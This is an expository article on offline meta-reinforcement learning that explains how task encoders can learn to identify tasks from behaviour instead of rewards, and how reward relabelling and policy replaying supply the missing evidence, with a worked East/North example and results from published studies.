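# Reward relabelling across tasks in offline reinforcement learning

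## Learning several tasks from stored data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. Reward relabelling reuses a stored record of what an agent did on one task by replacing the recorded reward with the reward another task would give for the same action. Researchers use it when an agent learns several tasks from stored data alone and must then infer from a few observations which task it is facing. The part of the agent that makes this inference can learn to ignore rewards, and relabelled data is one remedy.

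### One task and a fixed dataset

The standard mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The definition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also includes a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Other definitions use a fixed horizon H instead, which is the number of steps in an episode.

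The agent acts through a policy π(a | s), a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy is one with a high expected return, which is the expected sum of (discounted) rewards over an episode:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Each step the agent takes produces a transition, written (s, a, r, s′), which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The methods described below all use these transitions as their data.

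In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers transitions by acting in its environment and adjusts its policy as it goes. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets a fixed set of transitions and must find the best policy it can without interacting with the environment. Older papers call this "batch" reinforcement learning; Levine and colleagues prefer "offline" because "batch" in machine learning also means the small group of examples used for a single update. Offline learning is usually used when interacting with the environment would be expensive or dangerous. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a hospital can't run new experiments on its past patients but has their records.

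The policy that collected a stored dataset is called its behaviour policy, and it need not perform well. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents among the possible behaviour policies. Chen, Chi and colleagues note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the learner may not know which policies produced its data.

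An offline agent cannot correct its mistakes by trying actions during training. If an online agent overestimates the reward for an action, it eventually tries the action, receives less than it expected, and adds that transition to its data. An offline agent with the same mistaken belief collects no new transitions, so if the behaviour policy never took the action, the dataset contains nothing to contradict the belief, and more training on the same data adds no evidence. The agent discovers the error only after training has ended, when it is already acting on it.

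Levine and colleagues calculate how much harm this can do in the worst case. They assume an unusually easy setting, in which the learner sees the best action for every stored state and only has to imitate it. Suppose the resulting policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. One error can carry the agent into states the data never covered, where the error rate may be higher and more errors can follow, so the bound on mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner can also gather fresh states with its own policy and see the best actions there, the bound grows only as Hε. For an episode of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms come to 40 mistakes and 0.2. Real policies may make fewer mistakes than the bound allows.

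### A family of tasks

Stored data often comes from more than one task. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumber. It could learn to make an onion and carrot soup from recordings of both, without new practice. Pooling data this way is meant to help the agent learn what the tasks have in common, so that it can handle a new one quickly.

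Researchers formalize this by assuming a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, and a probability distribution p(M) from which tasks are drawn. The tasks may differ in their reward functions, their transition functions, or both. The most important case here is when only the rewards differ, so the same body obeys the same physics but is rewarded for different movements. In the field's simulated benchmarks, one family of tasks requires a four-legged robot to run in a given direction, another requires it to reach a given spot, and a third requires a two-legged "half-cheetah" to hold a given speed.

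Each training task has its own dataset and usually its own behaviour policy. In *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, Li, Vuong and colleagues (2019) trained a separate agent on each task and kept the transitions it generated during training, between 30,000 and 600,000 per task depending on the task family. An agent learning to run east spends much of its time running east, so the transitions it generates reflect that task.

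That brings in state-action overlap, the extent to which datasets from different tasks contain the same state-action pairs. If one random policy had collected all the datasets, the overlap would be high, since every task would have records of much the same behaviour and only the rewards would differ. If each behaviour policy was busy solving its own task, and the tasks call for different behaviour, the overlap can be low. (With continuous states and actions an exact repeat hardly ever occurs, so in practice the question is whether the datasets visit the same regions about equally often.)

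Li and colleagues deliberately leave the goal location and target speed out of the state, so the agent can't tell from the state which task it is in. They found, however, that an agent could do well on one popular benchmark without identifying its task. A simulated humanoid earns a constant bonus for staying upright plus a weight α times the inner product of its velocity and the target direction, minus some small penalties. Earlier work had set the bonus to 5 and α to 0.25, so standing still earned nearly as much reward as running. A policy trained on data from a single direction scored about 993 on unseen directions, against 988 for agents trained separately on each. Li and colleagues raised α to 1.25, which made the direction matter.

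### The task encoder and the policy

The usual design splits the agent into two parts, one that infers the task and one that acts on the inference. It comes from PEARL, an algorithm that Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes PEARL as a landmark and a frequent benchmark.

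The task encoder, which Li and colleagues call the task inference module, infers the current task from a context set C, a small set of transitions from that task (64 in their experiments). It outputs a probability distribution over a task vector z, a list of numbers (20 in their experiments) that represents the task. Training determines what each number means. The distribution, usually written q(z | C), is an approximate posterior, meaning the agent's belief about z after it has seen the context set.

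Rakelly and colleagues build this belief one transition at a time. For each transition the network outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) over z with its own mean μₙ and variance σₙ², and the encoder multiplies the Gaussians together. The product is again a Gaussian, with variance and mean

1/σ² = Σₙ 1/σₙ²  and  μ = σ² Σₙ μₙ/σₙ²

for each component of z. Confident transitions pull the mean harder than vague ones, and every extra transition narrows the result. The order of the transitions makes no difference, which is as it should be, because in an MDP an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify the task. The formula also treats each transition as separate evidence. Sixty-four identical transitions, each with variance 1, give a posterior with variance 1/64, even though a reader of the data would learn no more from the sixty-fourth than from the first.

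The policy π(a | s, z) chooses actions based on the state and a value of z drawn from the posterior, so the same network can make the agent run east for one z and north for another. One can think of z as standing in for the part of the state that the agent can't see. If z identifies the task correctly, choosing actions becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Training needs a way to say how far apart two beliefs are, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q it is

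KL(p ‖ q) = E_p[ log p(z) − log q(z) ],

the average, over values drawn from p, of how much more probable p makes them than q does, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't a true distance, since swapping p and q can change the answer. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same variance σ² it reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²), so two beliefs of variance 1 whose means lie 2 apart have a KL divergence of 2.

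No label says what z ought to be, so the encoder has to learn from its usefulness to the rest of the agent. In PEARL the signal comes through the critic, a network Q(s, a, z) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. Li and colleagues adapt this to stored data in two phases. They first train a separate value function Qᵢ on each task i with an existing offline algorithm, and then train one shared network Q_D to reproduce all of them, with z as its only indication of which one to reproduce. For a state-action pair and a context set Cᵢ from task i, the loss is

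(Qᵢ(s, a) − Q_D(s, a, zᵢ))² + β KL(q(z | Cᵢ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where zᵢ is a draw from q(z | Cᵢ), N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian and β is 0.1. The squared term rewards an encoder whose z lets the shared network pick the right value function. The KL term pulls every posterior towards the same standard Gaussian, which discourages the encoder from packing more into z than the job requires.

PEARL collects new transitions throughout training, so it is not an offline method. It draws its context sets from recent transitions so that they resemble what the agent will see when it explores a new task. When Rakelly and colleagues drew context sets from the whole history instead, performance dropped significantly. An offline learner has no recent data, so its context sets for a task come from that task's stored dataset, whatever behaviour policy produced it.

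*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) both still use an encoder that maps a context set to z and a policy that takes z as input, though their encoders and training losses differ from PEARL's. Nakhaei and colleagues also show why the encoder's accuracy matters. In their bound on the error of a value estimate, a per-step reward error of ε caused by inferring the wrong z can contribute up to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at their discount of 0.99. They found that task inference was the largest source of error in predicting the next state in most experiments.

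### Testing on an unseen task

The test uses tasks from the same distribution that played no part in training. Li and colleagues mostly train on 10 tasks and test on 8 others. The agent receives neither the identity of the test task nor its reward function, and it starts with an empty context set, so it has to begin with a guess:

1. It draws z from the standard Gaussian and keeps it for a whole episode, acting as if that guess were right.
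2. It adds the transitions from the episode, with the rewards it actually received, to the context set.
3. The encoder computes a new posterior from the enlarged context set, and the agent draws a new z for the next episode.

The second and third steps then repeat. The network weights stay fixed throughout, so any improvement comes from a better z. Li and colleagues follow PEARL in not scoring the first two episodes, because the agent uses them to find out which task it faces. Nakhaei and colleagues instead start z at zero and update it at every step.

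Keeping a whole distribution over z helps in these early episodes because different draws lead the agent to try different behaviours, each for long enough to see whether it works. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single best guess, their agent could no longer solve a navigation task in which reward appears only close to the goal.

The context set at this stage comes from the agent's own behaviour, whereas the context sets in training came from the behaviour policies.

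### The East/North example

The rest of the discussion uses a small constructed example, not experimental data. Its rewards follow the pattern of the running-direction benchmarks, where the reward is the component of the agent's velocity in the target direction.

An agent moves on a plane. Its state is its position, and its action is its velocity (vₓ, vᵧ) for the next step, where vₓ is the eastward component and vᵧ the northward one. The reward is vₓ in task E and vᵧ in task N. The two tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. Each task has a stored dataset from a behaviour policy that already does well on that task. The constant c is a positive speed, the same in both datasets.

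| | Task E | Task N |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for velocity (vₓ, vᵧ) | vₓ | vᵧ |
| Behaviour policy | always east at speed c | always north at speed c |
| Velocities in the stored data | (c, 0) only | (0, c) only |
| Rewards in the stored data | c | c |

Position does not affect reward in either task, so the example ignores it from here on. A context set from E's data then repeats the velocity (c, 0) with reward c, and a context set from N's data repeats (0, c) with reward c. The two datasets have no velocity in common, so their state-action overlap is zero. In the test, the agent faces E or N without being told which, and the encoder has to infer z from the velocities and rewards of the agent's own first moves.

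## How a task encoder learns to ignore rewards

In the East/North example, an encoder can identify the correct task for every transition in the training data from the velocity alone. Such an encoder misidentifies the task when an agent in task E goes north.

### The wrong dependency

S, A and R are the states, actions and rewards in a context set, and Z is the identity of the task they came from. Li and colleagues define the fault as the encoder modelling P(Z | S, A), the probability of each task given the states and actions alone, when it should model P(Z | S, A, R), the probability given the rewards as well.

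P(Z | S, A) can correctly identify which dataset a behaviour resembles. In training, this also identifies the task, because each behaviour policy collected data only on its own task. At test time, the behaviour comes from the agent itself, so the dataset it resembles may not be the one for the current task.

The two velocities and two rewards in the example make four combinations:

| Velocity | Reward | Actual task | Answer from velocity alone | In the stored data? |
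|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, 0) | c | E | E | yes |
| (c, 0) | 0 | N | E | no |
| (0, c) | c | N | N | yes |
| (0, c) | 0 | E | N | no |

Across all four rows, neither the velocity nor the reward alone identifies the task. An encoder has to combine them, which is harder to learn than "east means E". The stored data contain only the two rows where that simpler rule gives the correct task.

Suppose the agent faces task E and its first draw of z sends it north. It receives a reward of 0 at every step. These rewards should rule out task N, which would have given a reward of c, but the shortcut encoder infers N from the northward movement alone. The agent then draws a z close to N's, runs north for another episode and adds more northward transitions to its context set. In a PEARL-style encoder, each of these transitions narrows the posterior around N, the wrong task, even though the rewards are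 still 0.

### Why training permits it

Bayes' rule shows when the two posteriors are the same. Let pᵢ be the probability of task i, dᵢ(s, a) the density with which its dataset visits the pair (s, a), and ρᵢ(r | s, a) the probability of reward r there. For a single transition,

P(i | s, a, r) = pᵢ dᵢ(s, a) ρᵢ(r | s, a) / Σⱼ pⱼ dⱼ(s, a) ρⱼ(r | s, a)

P(i | s, a) = pᵢ dᵢ(s, a) / Σⱼ pⱼ dⱼ(s, a).

Suppose the datasets have disjoint supports, meaning that no state-action pair occurs in more than one of them. For any stored pair, only one of the densities dⱼ is above zero. Each sum then has a single nonzero term, which cancels with the numerator, so both formulas give 1 for the task the pair came from and 0 for every other task. The posteriors therefore agree on all the training data and can disagree only on combinations that the data never contain, such as those in the second and fourth rows of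 the table.

The training loss depends on the encoder's outputs for stored context sets. Two encoders with the same outputs for all of those sets have the same loss, even if only one uses the rewards, so minimizing the loss doesn't favour that one. Which one training produces depends on the network and the optimizer. Li and colleagues say only that the encoder isn't guaranteed to learn the correct dependency, though they also call it the more complex of the two. Collecting more data with the same behaviour policies would not help, because the argument applies to datasets of any size.

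Real datasets usually overlap to some extent, but a context set contains many transitions, and a few revealing ones are enough to identify the task. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and 90% of each dataset lies in a region that both visit equally often, while the other 10% lies in regions that only one of them visits. An encoder that ignores rewards usually has to guess the task from a single transition. With 64 independently drawn transitions, it has to guess only when all 64 fall in the shared region, which happens with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.0012. Half of those guesses are right, so the encoder misidentifies the task for about one context set in 1,700, and using the rewards could improve its training loss only slightly.

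### How much the encoder takes from each part

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with mutual information. The mutual information I(U; V) is the amount by which knowing V reduces uncertainty about U, and it is zero when the two are independent. In their notation Z is the encoder's output, while M is the actual task. They split the context X into a behaviour-related part X_b, the states and actions, and a task-related part X_t, the rewards and next states. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

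I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b).

The first term on the right is what the encoder's output takes from rewards and next states beyond what the states and actions already reveal. The second is what it takes from the states and actions. (The split is not perfectly clean. If tasks differ in their dynamics, the states depend partly on the task as well as on the behaviour policy.)

They also prove that, up to a constant,

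I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X).

The goal is to maximize the middle quantity, the information about the actual task. A method that maximizes the upper bound may do so by raising I(Z; X_b), which mostly means getting better at recognizing behaviour policies. In their analysis, this happens with FOCAL, which trains the encoder to place context sets from the same dataset close together and those from different datasets far apart.

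If E and N are equally likely, identifying the task takes one bit. With the actual datasets, that bit comes entirely from I(Z; X_b), and the first term is zero. If both behaviour policies had instead chosen between east and north by tossing a coin, the velocity would contain no information about the task, and a perfect encoder would get the whole bit from the first term.

The first term is zero for every encoder, including one that would handle all four rows of the table correctly, because velocity already determines the reward throughout the stored data and the reward adds no information. Giving this term more weight in the training objective therefore can't fix the example. For that to help, the data would have to include the same velocity with different rewards.

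### Evidence from trained agents

Li and colleagues noticed the problem when their agent failed even though its components seemed to work. In the task family where a four-legged robot runs in a given direction, the single-task policies averaged a return of 957, compared with 921 for the agents that had generated the data. The shared network then learned to reproduce the single-task policies' value functions with a low loss. But the combined policy did badly even on the training tasks, and the robot often ran in the wrong direction.

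Since the single-task policies are good and the loss is low, task inference is the likely cause of the failure, and running the wrong way fits the East/North example. But that behavior alone doesn't prove that the encoder ignored rewards, because a policy might also run the wrong way if it received a z unlike any it had trained on.

Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, ran a more controlled test. They kept the trained agent and the test tasks the same and changed only the policy that collected the context set. In the ordinary condition, that policy was trained on the test task itself. In the out-of-distribution condition, they saved policies at various stages of training on all the tasks and used one from an arbitrary task to collect the context.

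They compared FOCAL with Offline PEARL, which trains PEARL's encoder and policy on stored data. They also trained an encoder with the true task descriptions as labels, which an agent would not normally have. The table gives average returns over five random seeds. The return with the ordinary context is before the arrow, and the return with the out-of-distribution context is after it. Higher returns are better.

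| Task family | Encoder with task labels | Offline PEARL | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Robot (reach a spot) | −4.89 → −5.84 | −5.40 → −6.74 | −6.06 → −7.34 |
| Ant-Dir (run in a direction) | 136.0 → 131.7 | 155.4 → 141.5 | 109.8 → 53.5 |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel (hold a speed) | −31.6 → −32.1 | −31.2 → −242.7 | −38.0 → −204.1 |
| Walker-Param (varying physics) | 232.7 → 221.2 | 259.1 → 254.7 | 225.4 → 193.3 |
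| Hopper-Param (varying physics) | 269.2 → 251.9 | 244.0 → 236.6 | 195.6 → 199.7 |

On Half-Cheetah-Vel, Offline PEARL did as well as the encoder with task labels when both were given ordinary contexts. With out-of-distribution contexts, the performance of Offline PEARL and FOCAL dropped sharply, while that of the encoder with labels barely changed. The new contexts must therefore have contained enough information to identify the task.

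The size of the collapse fits the idea that the encoder identified the policy that collected the context and inferred that policy's task instead of the agent's actual task. The agent would then run at some other task's target speed. Two speeds drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 3 differ by 1 on average. If an episode lasts 200 steps and the penalty at each step equals the speed error, running at the wrong speed lowers the return by about 200. The observed drops were 212 and 166. This is only a rough check, since some of the contexts came from barely trained policies that had no clear target speed yet.

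When Yuan and Lu used a random policy to collect the contexts, most of the collapse disappeared, with Offline PEARL scoring −35.4 and FOCAL −41.6. An encoder that ignored rewards everywhere could not have produced these scores, because random movement looks the same whatever the target speed is. A likely explanation is that each dataset includes transitions from early in training, when the agents for all tasks still moved more or less at random. The datasets overlap there, so the encoder has to use the rewards to identify the task, but it can ignore them where the trained policies behave differently. This matches the formulas above, in which the reward drops out of the posterior only for pairs that a single task visits.

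The losses in the other rows are smaller. In Point-Robot, an optimal policy scores about −5 and a random one about −9. Offline PEARL lost 1.34, a third of that range, and the encoder with labels lost 0.95. Yuan and Lu point out that the behaviour policies in Point-Robot move in different directions, so their datasets do not overlap. Labels can't help much then, because an encoder can predict the label from the states and actions as well as it can recognize the dataset. In the two families with varying physics, Offline PEARL lost very little.

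Li, Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar test, and their results make the contrast on Half-Cheetah-Vel look less sharp. All six of their methods with a task encoder fell, from between −22 and −37 to between −91 and −112. FOCAL went from −22 to −97. An encoder they trained to classify contexts by task label went from −25 to −91, so labels did not protect it. (Their results also include a method called "Supervised", but it learns from the policy and value losses without task labels and is no repeat of Yuan and Lu's.)

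Both tests use contexts from policies that belong to other tasks, which an agent would not normally receive. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen, 2024) reports tests in which the agent collects its own contexts, with returns scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. On new tasks from the training range, Offline PEARL fell from 99 with stored contexts to 49 with its own when a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. FOCAL fell from 61 to 42 when the robot had to run in a given direction. When the tasks differed in the mass of a hopping robot, none of the five methods lost more than about 1.5 points.

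They also tested when it helps to penalize an encoder for carrying information about the behaviour policy. If the wrong dependency is the problem, the penalty should help most where the tasks' policies differ most. The correlation between the penalty's benefit and the average distance between expert policies was 0.75 on tasks from the training range (p = 0.058) and 0.69 on tasks outside it (p = 0.086). Both correlations are in the expected direction, but there were too few task families to draw a firm conclusion.

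### Where the fault stays hidden

Researchers had trained agents on many tasks at once for years without running into this problem. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because they often used Atari games, where the state is an image of the screen and each game looks different. An encoder can identify the game from the state alone, in both training and testing, so ignoring rewards does no harm.

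The fault doesn't show up in online training because the agent collects data that correct it. If an agent in task E wrongly runs north during training, it stores a northward transition with reward 0 in E's data. Task N's data already include northward transitions with reward c, so the same velocity now appears with two different rewards, and the encoder can lower its loss by using the rewards. An offline agent collects no new data, so its encoder doesn't get this correction.

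In the original version of HumanoidDir, a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid is meant to run in a given direction, whether the encoder infers the right direction makes almost no difference to the score. A policy trained on one direction scored 993 on unseen directions, compared with 988 for agents trained separately on each. An episode lasts 200 steps and the bonus for staying upright is 5 per step, so a humanoid that stands still earns about 1,000. Videos show most of the separately trained agents doing this. After Li and colleagues gave speed more weight, agents trained on single tasks reached about 2,116, roughly double what standing still would earn.

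A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues thought it unfair to alter a benchmark in a way that favours the proposed method, and asked for results on both the original and altered versions. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but the original version is of little use for detecting wrong task inference, because a policy that does no task inference already gets the top score.

Some evaluations hide the fault through their choice of context. If the test context comes from the same kind of policy as the training contexts, the encoder can still identify the task by recognizing the behaviour, which is why Offline PEARL looked fine in Yuan and Lu's ordinary condition. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues call this arrangement unrealistic because someone must first collect data on the test task with a suitable policy, but it was still in use in 2026. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning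 with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026) gives the agent a small stored dataset from each test task. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) collects test contexts with the policy that supplied the training contexts.

### Shifted contexts and causal confusion

A change in the context data can hurt an agent even if its encoder uses rewards correctly. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (Pong, Nair and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose stored data come from a human operator who moves it smoothly. The robot's own exploration may be jittery. Because the encoder was not trained on jittery data, it may produce a z unlike those the policy was trained on.

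They tested this on a running-direction task by giving the same policy a task encoding z inferred first from stored data and then from its own exploration. The policy performed worse with the z from exploration. The posteriors inferred from exploration were also much farther from the standard Gaussian than those inferred from stored data, which suggests that the z values themselves were unusual.

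An encoder that infers the task from states and actions instead of rewards can still produce a normal-looking z. The agent that goes north in task E receives a z typical of task N, and the policy acts as it would in task N. A drop in return can't distinguish the two problems, because new contexts can cause both. A better test would keep a context set's states and actions but replace its rewards with another task's. If z stays the same, the encoder is ignoring the rewards.

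Jeong and colleagues argue that a task representation free of the behaviour policy's influence is necessary but not sufficient. When a test task lies outside the range of the training tasks, even a perfect encoder may produce a z outside the region on which the policy was trained.

The wrong dependency also resembles a known failure in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the light learns to brake only when it is on. If the light were hidden, the model would have to learn when to brake by looking at the road, so the extra information makes it drive worse.

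In both cases the network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer only as long as someone else is producing the data. Covering the dashboard light fixes the problem for the car without removing any information the network needs, but the encoder needs the velocity to interpret the reward. Without the velocity, it would have only the reward, which is c in both stored datasets.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal explanation of such failures and attributes them to limited data combined with a change in the states the agent visits. But it accepts that a cause hidden from the learner could produce errors even with unlimited data. When supports are disjoint, limited data can't explain the wrong dependency, because the two posteriors agree on a stored dataset of any size.

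### What recent papers call it

The problem has no settled name. Jeong and colleagues use "behavior-policy shortcut" for an encoder that identifies the task by recognizing the policy that collected the data. Qian and colleagues discuss the problem under "context distribution shift", a term they also apply to the plain change in context data that Pong and colleagues describe. Qian and colleagues reserve "inherent pattern dilemma" for the wider result, an agent that has overfitted to its behaviour policies and explores too little. They also count MDP ambiguity, in which the data fit more than one task, among the causes of this dilemma. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2024) calls the problem a spurious relationship and argues that earlier losses for telling tasks apart, including the triplet loss, had not removed it.

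The similarly named "task representation shift" in *Scrutinize What We Ignore* (2024) is the change in z during training, as updates to the encoder alter the input that the policy has been learning from. This is a different phenomenon, and it can occur even when the encoder captures reward information well.

Qian and colleagues use the chain rule to define a behaviour-invariant representation as one for which I(Z; X_t | X_b) is high and I(Z; X_b) is low. No encoder can meet this definition on the East/North data, because I(Z; X_t | X_b) is always zero there.

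In other recent work, Nakhaei and colleagues bound the value error by assuming that z is nearly as informative as the true task identity, whichever context from that task the encoder is given. But when the shortcut encoder is given northward movement in task E, it produces a z that predicts a reward of c for going north, while the true reward is 0. With this per-step error of c, the bound allows a value error of up to 100c.

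## Relabelling with the true reward functions

Reward relabelling gives the encoder examples of the same movement with different rewards, which the stored data lack. It takes a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) from task i, replaces r with Rⱼ(s, a), the reward task j would give for the same state and action, and adds the relabelled transition to task j's data. This is simplest when the researcher has the reward function of every training task and can compute Rⱼ(s, a) exactly.

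### The East/North data after relabelling

N's northward transitions get reward 0 under E's reward function, so relabelling adds them to E's data with that reward. It also adds E's eastward transitions to N's data with reward 0, as N's reward function specifies. The training data now include all four combinations of velocity and reward, each with the correct task, without any new agent runs.

Suppose each dataset is now half original and half relabelled. Both tasks have as many eastward transitions as northward ones, so an encoder that ignores rewards cannot identify the task better than chance. For a northward transition, the probability of task E is 1/2 given the velocity alone. Given the reward as well, it is 1 if the reward is 0 and 0 if the reward is c.

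The proportion of relabelled transitions matters. If they make up only 10% of each dataset, a random context set of 64 transitions from E still has about 58 eastward ones. An encoder could then ignore the rewards, identify the task from the majority direction, and be wrong less than once in a trillion context sets. Using the rewards would therefore hardly lower the loss, even though the relabelled data would contain evidence that they matter.

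### MDP ambiguity

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), came to relabelling by asking whether a single task could have produced the data of two. They illustrate the problem with a blue circle and a yellow circle. One stored trajectory reaches the blue circle and earns a reward there, and another does the same at the yellow circle. The data could come from two tasks that each reward one circle, or from one task that rewards both. We can't tell which from the trajectories, because neither agent visited the other's circle.

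They call this MDP ambiguity. Each task's reward function, transition function and behaviour policy together determine a distribution over transitions (s, a, r, s′). The data are ambiguous if, for some pair of tasks i and j, a single possible MDP produces i's distribution under one policy π and j's under another policy π′. Otherwise the data are identifiable.

The original East/North data are ambiguous. A task with reward vₓ + vᵧ gives a reward of c for going either east or north, so two agents with different policies could have produced both datasets in that one task. Someone who knew that E and N were the only possible tasks could rule this out, but a neural network doesn't have that information. Dorfman and colleagues therefore look for a condition that guarantees identifiability for any set of possible MDPs.

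Their condition is that for every two tasks, the datasets share a state-action pair on which the tasks differ, either in the reward or in the probabilities of the next state. No single MDP can then explain both datasets, because it would have to match both tasks on that pair. The relabelled East/North data meet the condition, since northward movement now appears in both datasets with different rewards.

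Identifiable data can still produce an encoder with the wrong dependency. Identifiability requires only that a distinguishing pair has a nonzero chance of appearing in both datasets. East/North with 10% relabelled data meets this condition, but an encoder that relies on the majority direction still does almost perfectly in training.

### Policy replaying and its offline version

To get identifiable data, Dorfman and colleagues propose policy replaying. For each task, the researcher picks one of the behaviour policies at random, runs it in that task for an episode, and repeats. The agent that learned to reach the blue circle also runs in the yellow task, where it reaches the blue circle and earns nothing. Every task ends up with data from the same mixture of policies.

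They prove that this makes the data identifiable if each original policy, run in its own task, visits at least one pair that distinguishes that task from each of the others. When the tasks share their dynamics, a policy visits the same pairs in any of them, so the distinguishing pair appears in both datasets. When the dynamics differ, the policy might never reach that pair in the other task, but then its two runs must have diverged at some pair that both visited and on which the tasks differ. Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable, because swapping the policies would add nothing useful if neither agent had ever reached a circle.

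Policy replaying needs new episodes, so Dorfman and colleagues offer it as advice to people who haven't collected their data yet. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, however, a fixed policy would have moved in the same way in either task, and the stored trajectory already shows what it would have done. Only the rewards need recomputing. Reward relabelling is thus policy replaying done afterwards. (This holds for a fixed policy. An agent that was still learning would have reacted to the different rewards.)

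Relabelling rewards doesn't work when tasks differ in their dynamics, because the stored next states would be wrong. In one test domain, called Wind, an agent has to reach a goal at distance 1 while a constant wind, different in each task, pushes it by up to 0.05 per step along each axis. Two winds can differ by 0.1 per step, so after ten identical actions the agents could be 1 apart along each axis, which is the distance from the start to the goal. The policy would also have chosen different actions from those new positions.

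### What relabelling did in the experiments

Dorfman and colleagues combined relabelling with a learning algorithm in BOReL (Bayesian Offline Reinforcement Learning). Its encoder reads the agent's history step by step and outputs a Gaussian over a vector of five numbers. A decoder network uses that vector to predict the reward for a given state and action. The decoder is trained to predict rewards over a whole trajectory, including steps the encoder hasn't yet seen. The policy receives the Gaussian's mean and variance, so it can choose actions that reduce its uncertainty. PEARL instead acts on a single draw, an approach known as Thompson sampling.

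A trajectory here consists of several consecutive episodes on one task, usually two. Relabelling replaces the first or last half with episodes from another task and recomputes their rewards using the original task's reward function. In East/North, a relabelled trajectory for task E would have an eastward episode with reward c and a northward one with reward 0. If the eastward episode comes first, the decoder has to predict from it that going north will earn nothing. Without relabelling, the decoder could always predict c and be right.

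The pseudo-code in the supplement by Dorfman and colleagues describes a different step, in which half of a task's own episodes receive another task's rewards. Taken literally, this would produce an eastward episode with reward c followed by one with reward 0, a sequence that neither E nor N could generate. Only the version in the main text amounts to policy replaying.

They tested the agent on new tasks and measured its average reward over the first two episodes (four in Gridworld), when finding the goal quickly matters most. Each result averages three random seeds. The table covers the five domains in which only the rewards differed.

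| Domain | What the agent must find | Reward | Training tasks | Effect of relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | a cell in a 5 × 5 grid | 1 at the goal, −0.1 elsewhere | 21 | large |
| Semi-circle | a point on a semi-circle of radius 1 | 1 within 0.2 of the goal, 0 elsewhere | 80 | large |
| Ant-Semi-circle | the same kind of goal, with a four-legged robot | as above, minus a small penalty for effort | 80 | large |
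| Half-Cheetah-Vel | a running speed between 0 and 3 | minus the speed error and a small penalty for effort | 100 | little |
| Reacher-Image | a point on a quarter circle, using camera images | minus the distance to the goal | 50 | little |

In the first three domains the reward is sparse, meaning it's the same almost everywhere except near the goal. Each training agent mostly visited its own goal, and without relabelling the final agent did poorly. In the other two domains the reward is dense, and different tasks give different rewards for nearly every movement, so some ordinary behaviour shared between the datasets was enough to distinguish the tasks.

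Policy replaying gave the same pattern in the two domains with varying dynamics. It made little difference in Wind, where the agents all travelled along much the same line and the wind affected them at every step, but a large difference in Escape-Room, where the agent has to find an opening in a circular wall and only the position of the opening changes.

The clearest evidence of what goes wrong without relabelling comes from Semi-circle, for which Dorfman and colleagues plotted where the agent expected a reward. With relabelling, the agent initially treated the whole semi-circle as possible and ruled out each part it visited without finding a reward. Without relabelling, it believed the goal was at the first point it reached, even though it had received no reward there. Most training trajectories that reached the semi-circle did so at the goal, so the agent could usually infer the goal from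 its own position. On a new task, if the goal and the point of arrival are both random, that belief is right only about one time in eight.

Even without relabelling, the data probably included some examples that distinguished the tasks. In these experiments, the training agents started each episode at a random position in a large region. In Ant-Semi-circle, that region included the semi-circle, so some episodes must have begun at another task's goal and earned no reward there. These episodes should have been enough to meet the condition for identifiability, yet the agent without relabelling still did poorly. A likely reason is that they were too rare to affect training much.

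Encoders can fail on Half-Cheetah-Vel despite the weak effect there. It was the task family on which Offline PEARL collapsed when Yuan and Lu tested it with contexts from other policies. Dorfman and colleagues let the agent collect its own context, and their encoder learned by predicting rewards, so their test was easier in at least one respect.

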